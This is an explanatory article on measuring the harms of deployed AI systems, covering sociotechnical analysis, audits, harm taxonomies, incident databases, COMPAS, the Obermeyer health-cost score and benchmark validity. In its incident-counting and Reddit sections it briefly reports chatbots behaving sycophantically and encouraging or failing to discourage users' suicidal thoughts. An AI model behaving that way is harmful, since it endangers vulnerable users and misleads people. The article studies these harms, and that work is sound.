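# Measuring power, accountability and societal harm in deployed AI systems

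## What does it mean to study an AI system in use?

The study of deployed AI systems examines how AI systems affect people once an organisation has put them into use, as opposed to how models behave under test. Examples include software that ranks job applicants, scores benefit claims or estimates whether a defendant will return to court, and more recently the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. Researchers ask who benefits from a system, who is harmed by it, who holds power over it and who has to answer for it. They use statistics and experiments, interview people, and spend time observing how offices, courts and hospitals work.

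A model may have identical code on a developer's test machine and in a welfare office, but an error can leave someone unable to pay rent only in the office. A researcher also needs to study the model there to find out who reads its output, how much time that person has, and what a claimant can do about a wrong decision.

### A benefits office

An invented example helps to distinguish the main ideas. A town called Thorpe pays housing support to people on low incomes, and 10,000 households claim it each year. The benefits office suspects that some of these households hide earnings, so it buys a model from a software company. The model uses details of each claim, such as income, household size and changes of address, to give the claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. When a claim scores above 80, the office stops payment until the claimant proves they are entitled to it.

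People who argue about an AI system in use often treat four separate questions as one: whether the model predicts well, whom its use hurts or helps, who controls it, and who must answer for its mistakes.

Prediction is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the model flags 500 claims, of which 150 are fraudulent. It then finds three quarters of the fraudulent claims, far more than the ten or so that 500 claims drawn at random would contain. But the other 350 flagged claims were made by honest people.

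These figures depend on somebody knowing which claims are fraudulent. Fraud means deceiving on purpose, and a claim form doesn't record whether the claimant intended to deceive. Social scientists use the word construct for an abstract quality like this, such as fairness or need, that they have to infer because nobody can observe it directly. They measure a proxy instead, which is an observable quantity that stands for the construct. The company behind Thorpe's model used past claims that investigators had closed for misreported income as its proxy. Some of those claimants had lied and others had misread the form, so the model gives high scores to people who resemble either group.

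Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness result directly from mismatches between a construct and the measure used for it. One of their examples, drawn from a Human Rights Watch investigation, is the software for Universal Credit, the British benefits system, which added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period. A worker whose £1,000 monthly salary arrived on 30 March and again on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and receive too little in benefits. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives a simpler example from hiring, where past salary is used as a measure of an employee's quality. An employer who relies on it will tend to give a low rank to anyone whose previous employers underpaid them.

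Even if the model predicts well, it may help some people and hurt others. Taxpayers gain when Thorpe stops a fraudulent claim, and other claimants may gain if the office spends the savings on them. The 350 honest households lose their payments, at least for a time. Suppose people with irregular wages, such as agency cleaners, make up a fifth of all claimants but 210 of those 350. An overall accuracy figure would not show that most of the harm falls on them.

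A harm, in this field, is a setback to someone's interests or life that results from a system's use. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), a paper about the harms of forecasting, finds three senses of the word in philosophy and law: damage to a thing, unjust or wrongful treatment, and what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called the "defeating of an interest". In Thorpe, a fraudster who loses an undeserved payment suffers a setback that few people would call a wrong, while a claimant whom the model flags because of nationality is wronged even if a caseworker clears the claim within the hour and the money arrives on time. Anyone who wants to count harms first has to decide how to treat such cases. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University reserves "harm" for negative effects that have occurred and uses "hazard" for the probability of future ones.

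Several organizations share control over the model. The software company chose the training data and keeps the formula secret. The office set the threshold at 80. The ministry that funds the office gave it a savings target, and with a lower target the office might have set the threshold at 95. Claimants had no part in these choices, and they cannot refuse the scoring without giving up the benefit. With a more accurate model, fewer claimants would receive a wrong decision, but they would have no more control over how they are scored.

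When an honest claimant asks why the money has stopped, the caseworker points to the score. The company points to its contract, which describes the score as advice. The ministry says the office makes the decisions. All three may be telling the truth. Accountability is a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. The claimant needs to find such a body, perhaps a tribunal or an ombudsman, with authority over whoever was at fault.

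Answering one of the four questions rarely answers another. For example, a useless model does little damage if office staff ignore it, and people can use an excellent one to enforce a cruel rule very efficiently.

### The same model in two offices

Marley, a neighbouring town, buys the same model and sets the same threshold. It receives the same number and mix of claims, and the model flags 500 of them, including 350 honest ones. The offices differ in everything around the model.

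| | Marley | Thorpe |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers who check flagged claims | 10 | 2 |
| Payment during the check | Continues | Stops at once |
| Time to decide an appeal | 2 weeks | 4 months |
| What the ministry rewards | Correct decisions | Money saved |
| Honest claimants who lose payments | 10, for two weeks each | 150 for four months each, and 200 for good |

A test of the model on its own would give the same result for Marley and Thorpe, but honest claimants fare worse in Thorpe. In Marley, a caseworker phones the claimant and clears up most of the mistakes within days. Ten honest claimants wrongly lose their payments, but they soon win them back on appeal. In Thorpe, all 350 honest claimants lose their payments at once. 150 of them appeal and win, while the other 200 can't find the right documents, don't understand the letter or give up waiting.

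Thorpe's practices also make its records unreliable. Suppose the office logs every stopped claim as confirmed fraud unless the claimant wins an appeal. It will then report that 350 of 500 flags were correct, or 70%, when the true figure is 30%. If the company later retrains the model on those records, the new version will give high scores to people who resemble the 200 wrongly flagged claimants who gave up. The difficulty of appealing therefore affects both the model's recorded accuracy and, after retraining, its predictions.

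A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives that determine what it does in use. Thorpe and Marley share one model but have two sociotechnical systems. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a 2024 brief for the research institute Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf argue that an AI system that functions perfectly can still fail in practice because of how people use it or how it interacts with institutions. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, likewise trace harms to the interaction between technology and its social and cultural setting.

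Real cases are less tidy than the two towns. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) discusses the risk scores that American judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. A developer may guarantee that, at certain thresholds, the tool will keep racial disparity below some level. But judges follow the scores only some of the time, and if they depart from them more often for some kinds of defendant, the guarantee no longer describes what happens in court. The paper also describes the sociologist Steve Barley's study of two otherwise identical hospitals that acquired CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians were already struggling over status, and they began to fight over who would manage the scanner and who would interpret its images.

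Both the office and the AI model contributed to the harm in Thorpe. Thorpe could prevent most of it without changing the model, by paying people while it checks their claims. But two caseworkers could hardly have picked out and stopped 500 claims without software, and if the model flagged half as many honest people, Thorpe would wrongly stop half as many payments. Chen and Metcalf therefore present sociotechnical analysis as a complement to technical analysis, which is still needed to find out whether the code works at all.

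Deciding where to stop is harder. The ministry's budget, local rents and the politics of welfare all affect what happens in Thorpe. Selbst and colleagues concede that nobody can study everything at once. They advise drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and at least one social one, such as the model and the caseworker, and stating what lies outside it. That makes the work feasible, though it leaves a good deal to the judgement of whoever draws the boundary.

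### Where the field came from

The word "socio-technical" comes from field studies that the Tavistock Institute, a research organisation in London, began in Britain's newly nationalised coal mines in 1949. Trist (1981) recalls in his first-hand account, *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, that productivity was failing to keep pace with mechanisation and that absenteeism averaged 20%. The mechanised "longwall" method had split the work into single tasks under coercive supervision. At one South Yorkshire colliery, miners in a new seam had instead formed small groups that exchanged roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. These groups had low absenteeism, few accidents and high output.

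Trist concluded that economic performance and job satisfaction both depend on how well the equipment and the organisation of work fit each other. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, because better roof control had also allowed the men in the new seam to use a different mining method, "shortwall". It did show that mechanised work could be organised in more than one way, and studies in many other industries followed during the 1950s and 1960s.

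Auditing has a separate origin, in American campaigns against racial discrimination. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes how civic groups and researchers worked together in the 1940s and 1950s to gather evidence of discrimination. No statute yet protected civil rights, so the groups had to rely on persuasion, which required information. Paired testing grew out of this work. *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* (Turner and James, 2015) traces it to community "audits" of housing in the 1950s. Two testers of different races, with matching incomes and housing needs, ask the same landlord or agent about the same type of home, and each immediately records how they were treated. The first national audit of this kind, in 1977, included 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas.

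In *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, Gaddis (2017) explains that researchers use audit studies, a type of field experiment, when people would give socially acceptable answers in surveys and interviews rather than admit what they do. A landlord, for example, may deny discriminating but still show one tester fewer flats than the other. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) set out audit methods for detecting discrimination on internet platforms.

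In the 2010s a third group of researchers, mostly computer scientists, wrote mathematical definitions of fairness and built models to satisfy them. Selbst and colleagues objected in 2019 that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that a tool within such a system cannot be fair on its own. Researchers have since raised similar criticisms about generative AI. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that many benchmarks treat models as isolated predictors, which obscures how models, people and institutions shape one another's values.

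### Who does the work now

Vecchione and colleagues complain that people now apply the word "audit" to almost any empirical study of an algorithm. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define it more strictly as an independent assessment of a named system against stated expectations, with the aim of holding someone to account. The software company's engineers are testing their model if they measure its accuracy before selling it to Thorpe. A university team is conducting an audit if it obtains Thorpe's case files and checks them against a rule that a caseworker must read the claim before any payment stops. A company's own staff can also conduct an audit if they work separately from the people who built the system.

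Birhane and colleagues found 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, mainly from computing conferences. They did not search economics or sociology journals, so the full number must be higher. They also describe audits by journalists, regulators, civil society groups, law firms, consultancies and corporate teams. These auditors differ greatly in what they can see. In Thorpe, a team inside the software company could inspect the formula, but its employer would have an interest in the result. A regulator might have the power to demand the appeal records. A journalist or a tenants' association could investigate without anyone's permission and would probably hear first from the families who had lost their payments, but might never see the model.

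Technical safety researchers test and change models to prevent dangerous abilities or behaviour. They work in AI companies and in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, where they measure, for example, how much a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They may also alter a model's training data or its weights, the learned numbers inside it, to suppress unwanted behaviour, as the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes.

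## Which harms get counted, and who decides?

A researcher who wants to count the harms of AI systems needs a list of the kinds of harm to look for and a way to find cases. When Thorpe's benefits office stops an honest claimant's payment, the family loses its rent money, a caseworker treats them as suspected cheats, and a family member spends months gathering documents. The researcher has to decide whether to record this as one harm or three, and can record nothing if the family never tells anyone.

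### Five kinds of harm

Several later studies sort harms using the taxonomy in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023). Its five types include representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms. Representational harms reinforce the low standing of a social group. For example, web searches for first names associated with Black people brought up a larger share of adverts containing "arrest" than searches for names associated with white people. Allocative harms deprive people in marginalised groups of opportunities, resources or information. Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race, so some people saw fewer homes to rent or buy. Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some groups. Speech recognition software, for example, got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

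Interpersonal harms damage relations between people, or a person's sense of control over their own life. In one case, a woman left a controlling boyfriend, who then began to appear wherever she went. When her car's air conditioning kept switching off, she rang customer support and learned that someone else was connected to the car through its app. Societal harms affect institutions, culture, the economy or the environment. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from November 2024, when changes to Google's search algorithms threatened press freedom by cutting traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%.

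Shelby and colleagues built the taxonomy from earlier writing. They searched a computing database for phrases such as "algorithmic harm", followed citations, and ended with 172 articles and frameworks. They gave each new kind of harm a code, merged codes that overlapped, and sorted the resulting codes into groups. Earlier writers already largely agreed on what representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms were, and the team developed the other two types during the sorting. The team then went through the draft with engineers, product managers, ethicists and other researchers, and revised it.

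The eleven authors, nine of whom worked at Google, acknowledge that their sources were mainly academic, in English and Western in outlook. Campaigners who describe harms in their own terms are largely missing. The authors also warn against using the taxonomy to calculate how harmful a system is overall, since one case can fall under several types. Thorpe's family, for example, has suffered an allocative harm and perhaps a representational one.

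A harm may be named but not measured. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) sorted 791 measures from 257 computing papers into the same five types of harm: 29% were interpersonal, 26% societal, 25% allocative, 13% representational and 7% quality-of-service. It found no measure of violence or stalking through technology, the kind of harm in the case of the car. The societal measures covered only information and the environment, not politics, culture or the economy. It also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model, to a harm that users experienced.

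### How a harm gets into the record

The largest public collections of cases are incident databases. Volunteers send news articles, and occasionally court filings or social media posts, to the AI Incident Database, where human editors decide which ones describe an incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor in which language models sort clusters of news stories. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor. Part of the difference arises because the OECD monitor groups stories within a four-day window, so a case that returns to the news months later can appear as a new incident.

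Few people choose what enters the volunteer database. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of its incidents, which mostly involved systems from American companies.

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system contributed to it, record it, and pass the record to someone who reports it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. A fatal self-driving car crash passes through these steps easily. Their example of a case that doesn't is a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language. No victim can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the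 model.

The 1,331 incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) are similarly skewed, because slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. The accounts also all came from third parties, such as journalists, litigants or regulators, rather than from children.

Complaints and lawsuits can add cases that no newspaper covered, but only where somebody has grounds to complain. In the EU, a person whose data a company misuses can go to a regulator and claim compensation, but a reader who sees less independent news has no comparable claim. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether this affects what companies disclose. US securities law makes listed companies tell investors about risks that could matter to them, so the team compared 1,901 AI incidents with the companies' filings before and after each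 one. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk in 67% of cases involving system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of cases involving societal harms. The team can't tell whether the societal harms cost the companies nothing or whether the companies chose not to disclose the cost, though they lean towards the first explanation.

The number of lawsuits is an unreliable measure of harm too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, cautions that filing rates reflect the legal market's response to AI as much as the harm itself. A law firm that wins one case has good reason to look for more. Developers can collect much fuller records of their own systems' failures, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse records that stay inside the company. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report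 serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

### Looking for new harms on Reddit

People also describe harms online without complaining to anyone official. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, dated from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model picked out about 575,000 posts that described harm from AI or serious distress about it. The model summarised each of these posts, extracted short phrases such as "sycophancy and excessive agreement", and merged the duplicates. It then arranged the 20,000 most common phrases into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers gave it no existing taxonomy, although its training data may well have included some.

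User frustration was the largest category, with 45% of posts, many of them routine complaints about software. Errors and fabrications came next at 16%, then psychological distress at 14%. The narrower groups are more informative. Privacy split into four groups, including companies training models on people's data without consent. The researchers say privacy is a single item in the expert-made MIT AI Risk Repository. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over an AI companion that a company had altered or withdrawn. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and temporarily withdrew the older GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. The researchers found no direct equivalent for this grief in any expert taxonomy they reviewed.

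Reddit posts also leave out some harms. Of the 24 risk types in the MIT repository, the new taxonomy fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three, including the centralisation of power. More than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the person writing, and few people can trace a shift in power to one product. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

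Two researchers checked 50 of the posts selected by the first filter and found that only 35 were about AI harm. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts don't belong in the collection, though the later sorting should have removed some of them. The method is good at finding harms that nobody had listed, but it cannot show how common they are.

### Why more reports need not mean more harm

The number of recorded incidents depends on how often people use a system, how often its use causes harm, and how often that harm gets recorded. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes all three. The figures below are invented and describe a country whose benefits offices all use software like Thorpe's.

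| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Payments wrongly stopped, per 1,000 claims | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Payments wrongly stopped, in total | 10,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| Share of these that reach a database | 1% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 300 | 160 |

In year 2, a scandal prompts journalists to look for cases, and recorded incidents triple. Wrongly stopped payments rise by only a fifth, and the risk for each claim falls by 40%. In year 3, the press loses interest, and recorded incidents drop by almost half while wrongly stopped payments rise by a third. Both changes in reporting are realistic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that public attention inflates the count in the AI Incident Database, and that coverage may decline as AI becomes routine.

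Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these quantities in a real case. They looked at conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. By the team's count, those entries described two instances of harm for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that summarised a wider pattern, one of them based on OpenAI's own statement about its users.

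The team then combined OpenAI's published figures with estimates of chatbot use, and calculated that the relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, though their share fell from about 60% to 33%. These numbers are rough because the team assumed that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. OpenAI had also measured the responses on especially challenging conversations, so the true shares may well be lower. The team's model gave a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, and a 32% chance that the data showed no clear trend.

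### Can one list serve every setting?

Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, object to general lists of harm. They argue that harm depends on where people use a system, yet researchers write taxonomies for types of technology, such as image or speech generators, and rarely for social settings. Evaluators then concentrate on what they can test in the model alone, and the developer ends up deciding which harms matter most.

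Berman and colleagues' main example is language. If a model works badly in an Indigenous language, an evaluator may call this an unfair gap in performance, and the developer may try to close it by collecting more text. But some Māori and Aboriginal Australian communities care more about controlling their language data and passing on cultural knowledge than about access to language technology, and the evaluator has defined the problem before asking them. Berman and colleagues add that an outsider has no common scale for weighing the two concerns. They would rather have affected communities and governments oversee AI systems in use and decide how to balance such harms, with taxonomies as one aid. The paper doesn't explain how to set this up.

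Shelby and colleagues had already argued for shared categories because people who use different words for the same harm struggle to work together. They intend their own list to expand or shrink depending on the setting. Common categories are also needed to compare one body of evidence with another. Allmendinger and colleagues could compare news reports with company filings only because they coded both with the same 24 risk types.

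Their results also partly support the critics, because whoever chooses how finely to divide the categories can change the headline result a good deal. With 24 types, companies had never disclosed the relevant risk in 50% of incidents. With seven broader types, the figure was 42%, and when any mention of harm from AI counted as disclosure, it was 26%.

The two positions are partly compatible. A Māori community could accept the term "quality-of-service harm" and still decide that it matters less than control over the language. Harms without a category are a harder problem, because a standard list gives nobody a reason to look for them. Shelby and colleagues concede that their taxonomy could divert attention from such harms.

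### When a harm becomes an impact

Organisations that assess AI systems often write about "impacts", which Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) describe in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* as proxies for harm that assessors construct so that someone can hold an organisation to account. In an environmental assessment, for instance, the impact is a change in the level of a pollutant in a river, and the harm is illness among people who drink the water. A regulator can measure the pollutant and order a company to change its plans, but the measurement leaves out much of what people living by the river experience.

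In 2018 Facebook worked with the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility to assess the platform's effect on human rights in Myanmar. Critics had accused Facebook of playing a key role in a conflict that forced 650,000 Rohingya refugees to flee to Bangladesh. The consultants listed impacts on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. Under security, they included the possibility that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. Metcalf and colleagues observe that the assessment did not mention the refugee crisis.

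An organisation cannot easily tell what its own assessment has missed. To know whether its list of impacts is complete, it would have to know what harms the system causes, but the assessment is how it looks for those harms. Metcalf and colleagues call this circular problem the "assessor's regress". To escape it, they think affected people and outside experts should help choose the impacts, and a body with the power to demand changes should judge the result. If Thorpe's benefits office drew up the list alone, it might count only successful appeals and miss the honest claimants who gave up.

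## How is an abstract harm turned into a number, and when is the number valid?

Researchers who agree on which harms to look for still have to count them, and many harms are hard to count because they are abstract. If two people find different numbers of demeaning sentences on the same page, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may mean different things by "demeaning". Social scientists have faced this problem for decades with concepts such as democracy and ideology, and they call their methods for handling it measurement theory.

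*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who evaluate generative AI should borrow measurement methods from the social sciences. It adapts a framework that Adcock and Collier published in a political science journal in 2001.

### From a word to a score

The framework has four levels. Wallach and colleagues illustrate them with text that demeans social groups.

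| Level | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by a term | Any text that could demean any group |
| Systematised concept | One explicit definition, tied to things people can observe | Certain language patterns aimed at women, people over 40 or disabled people |
| Measurement instrument | The procedure that yields the measurements | Trained annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up their counts |
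| Measurements | The resulting numbers or labels | A score for each of a chatbot's answers |

Suppose a company wants to know how much demeaning text its chatbot produces. It first chooses which groups to consider and adopts a definition, such as text with "dehumanizing or offensive associations". That is too vague to count, so the company draws on research on language to list observable patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs in an answer is an indicator, and the sum of the indicators is the answer's score. The company now has a systematised concept, but it hasn't yet decided who will do the counting.

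Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups may notice things that outsiders miss, and crowdworkers cost less but need more training. Whoever scores the answers needs guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a trial run to find the ambiguous cases. The company also has to choose which answers to score, because answers from ordinary conversations will give a different result from answers to questions testers wrote to provoke the chatbot.

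If the annotators find 30 matches in 1,000 answers, the matches could be spread over 30 answers or all be in one. The total also gives a comparison with an animal the same weight as a comparison with an object. Both result from the decision to add up the indicators, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell that anyone made that decision.

The patterns come from *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025). Speech act theory separates the words someone says from their purpose and their effects. "Can you pass the salt?" has the form of a question, but its purpose is to make a request, and its effect may be that someone passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues likewise treat demeaning a group as something a system does with words, and harm as an effect of those words, which is that they entrench a harmful social hierarchy. A count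 of demeaning answers therefore measures the chatbot's behaviour. To learn about the harm, the company would also need to know who read the answers and how the answers affected them.

### Disagreements about the concept

People can object to a measurement's definition or to the instrument that applies it. A disabled person might say that the definition's list of patterns should include calling disabled people "inspirational", while an engineer might find a bug in the instrument that leaves one pattern out of the total. Wallach and colleagues want developers to write the definition down separately from the instrument, so that people who can't read code can still argue about it.

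Wallach, Desai and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often go straight from a loose idea to a measurement instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotype benchmarks, gave crowdworkers only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts. Measuring hate speech raises a similar problem. A shorter version of their paper (2024) contrasts a definition based on promoting violence with one based on denying the basic standing of vulnerable groups. An instrument could match one definition closely and miss much of what the other covers.

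Some disputes that look mathematical are really about the concept. The best-known one concerns COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The company behind it replied that a high score meant the same probability of rearrest for both groups. Invented figures show how both can be true:

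| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Later rearrested | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk and rearrested | 40 | 16 |
| Share of high-risk labels that were correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of those not rearrested whom the tool labelled high-risk | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |

When the groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect tool can't equalise both the accuracy of its labels and its error rates across them. Jacobs and Wallach argue that choosing between the two means choosing between two ideas of fairness, and that framing this as mathematics hides the choice from the people it affects most. Both sides also counted arrests, which include false arrests and leave out crimes police never discover.

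### A health score that measured spending

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the software's inputs, its scores and the outcome it was built to predict, as well as the patients' medical records and insurance claims. Their main sample contained 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

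The hospital wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can observe that directly, because it depends on how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Hospitals assumed that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the manufacturer used future medical costs as a proxy for need. The software automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

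The researchers asked whether Black and white patients with the same score had the same outcomes afterwards. If R is the score and Y an outcome, an unbiased score should satisfy:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

This means the average outcome at any given score is the same for both groups. It was roughly true of costs, which at the median score averaged $5,147 in the following year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But health differed between the groups. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

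The software did not use race as an input. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, hospitals and doctors spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, software that predicts spending accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

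To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They repeatedly swapped a white patient just above the cut-off for a sicker Black patient just below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Changing the proxy in a real model had a smaller effect than in the simulation. The researchers trained three new models on the same data and looked at the patients each one scored in the top 3%. Black patients made up 14.1% of that group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. One reason for the smaller effect is that the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, while a model has to predict them.

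Human judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients go undiagnosed more often than white patients, the true gap is larger.

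### Seven checks on a measurement

Measurements can be unreliable, meaning they change when the thing they measure has not. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The health-care software, by contrast, could give every patient a stable score and still measure the wrong thing.

Jacobs and Wallach collect seven validity checks from political science, education and psychology, and apply most of them to the health-care software. The entries below for convergent and hypothesis validity use figures from Obermeyer and colleagues.

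| Type of validity | Question | Result for the health-care score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Yes: sicker patients generally cost more |
| Content | Does the measure capture the whole concept, and only that? | No: cost also reflects access to care |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other, validated measures of the concept? | Only partly: scores based on cost and on illness correlate strongly, but select very different shares of Black patients |
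| Discriminant | Does it avoid picking up other concepts? | No: it picks up differences in access, which vary with race |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that nobody used to build it? | Unequally: at the same score, Black patients had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes |
| Hypothesis | Do the results support what researchers already know? | Barely: Black patients had 1.9 chronic conditions on average and white patients 1.2, but their average scores were at the 52nd and 50th percentiles |
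| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help |

The checks are most useful together. A hospital that relied on face validity would have approved the software, and so would one that compared it with rival products, because the industry generally predicted cost too. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between measures with the same flaw gives a false sense of security.

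Consequential validity differs from the other six types because it concerns the effects of using a measure. An accurate measure can do serious harm if an employer or government misuses it, and some people would call that a bad decision rather than an invalid measurement. Jacobs and Wallach include consequences because measurements change how people understand and treat the thing being measured. When school districts judged teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, teachers began to teach to the test.

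### How published tests measure up

AI researchers now discuss validity more often, but many benchmarks still have little evidence of it. For *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, though almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

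The fault can be easy to miss. Bean and colleagues note that some benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers. The review by Bean and colleagues also required difficult judgements. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

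Automating an evaluation adds more stages that can go wrong. Many evaluators now ask one language model to grade another's answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines this practice using the checks that Jacobs and Wallach set out. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) addresses how errors compound when an evaluation of AI agents has several automated stages. If three stages were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

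### Why practitioners build their own

Companies could in principle use many published instruments to measure representational harms, which reinforce a group's low standing. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose jobs included evaluating systems based on language models. Half worked at big technology companies and the rest at start-ups, a non-profit and large firms in other industries. The interviewees knew of many such instruments, but no more than two of them used the same one, and five had found none they could use.

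Some instruments did not measure what the practitioners needed. One participant examined a dataset for gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. Others needed tests for workplace conversations or customer service, and general lists of stereotypes helped little there. Half were uneasy about any public benchmark because a model might have seen the answers during training. Even a sound test could produce a number that practitioners did not know how to interpret, and one participant asked, "when will this number become problematic?"

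Other obstacles were unrelated to quality. Data licences or security rules kept teams from using some instruments, and some teams had no time to search for one. One organisation wanted a set of about 30 test cases that the system must always pass, which is hard to extract from a benchmark with thousands of items. Several participants gave low priority to measuring harms they didn't know how to fix. In *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier version of the study, some participants said their colleagues saw no point in measuring openly demeaning text because they thought modern models were so unlikely to produce it.

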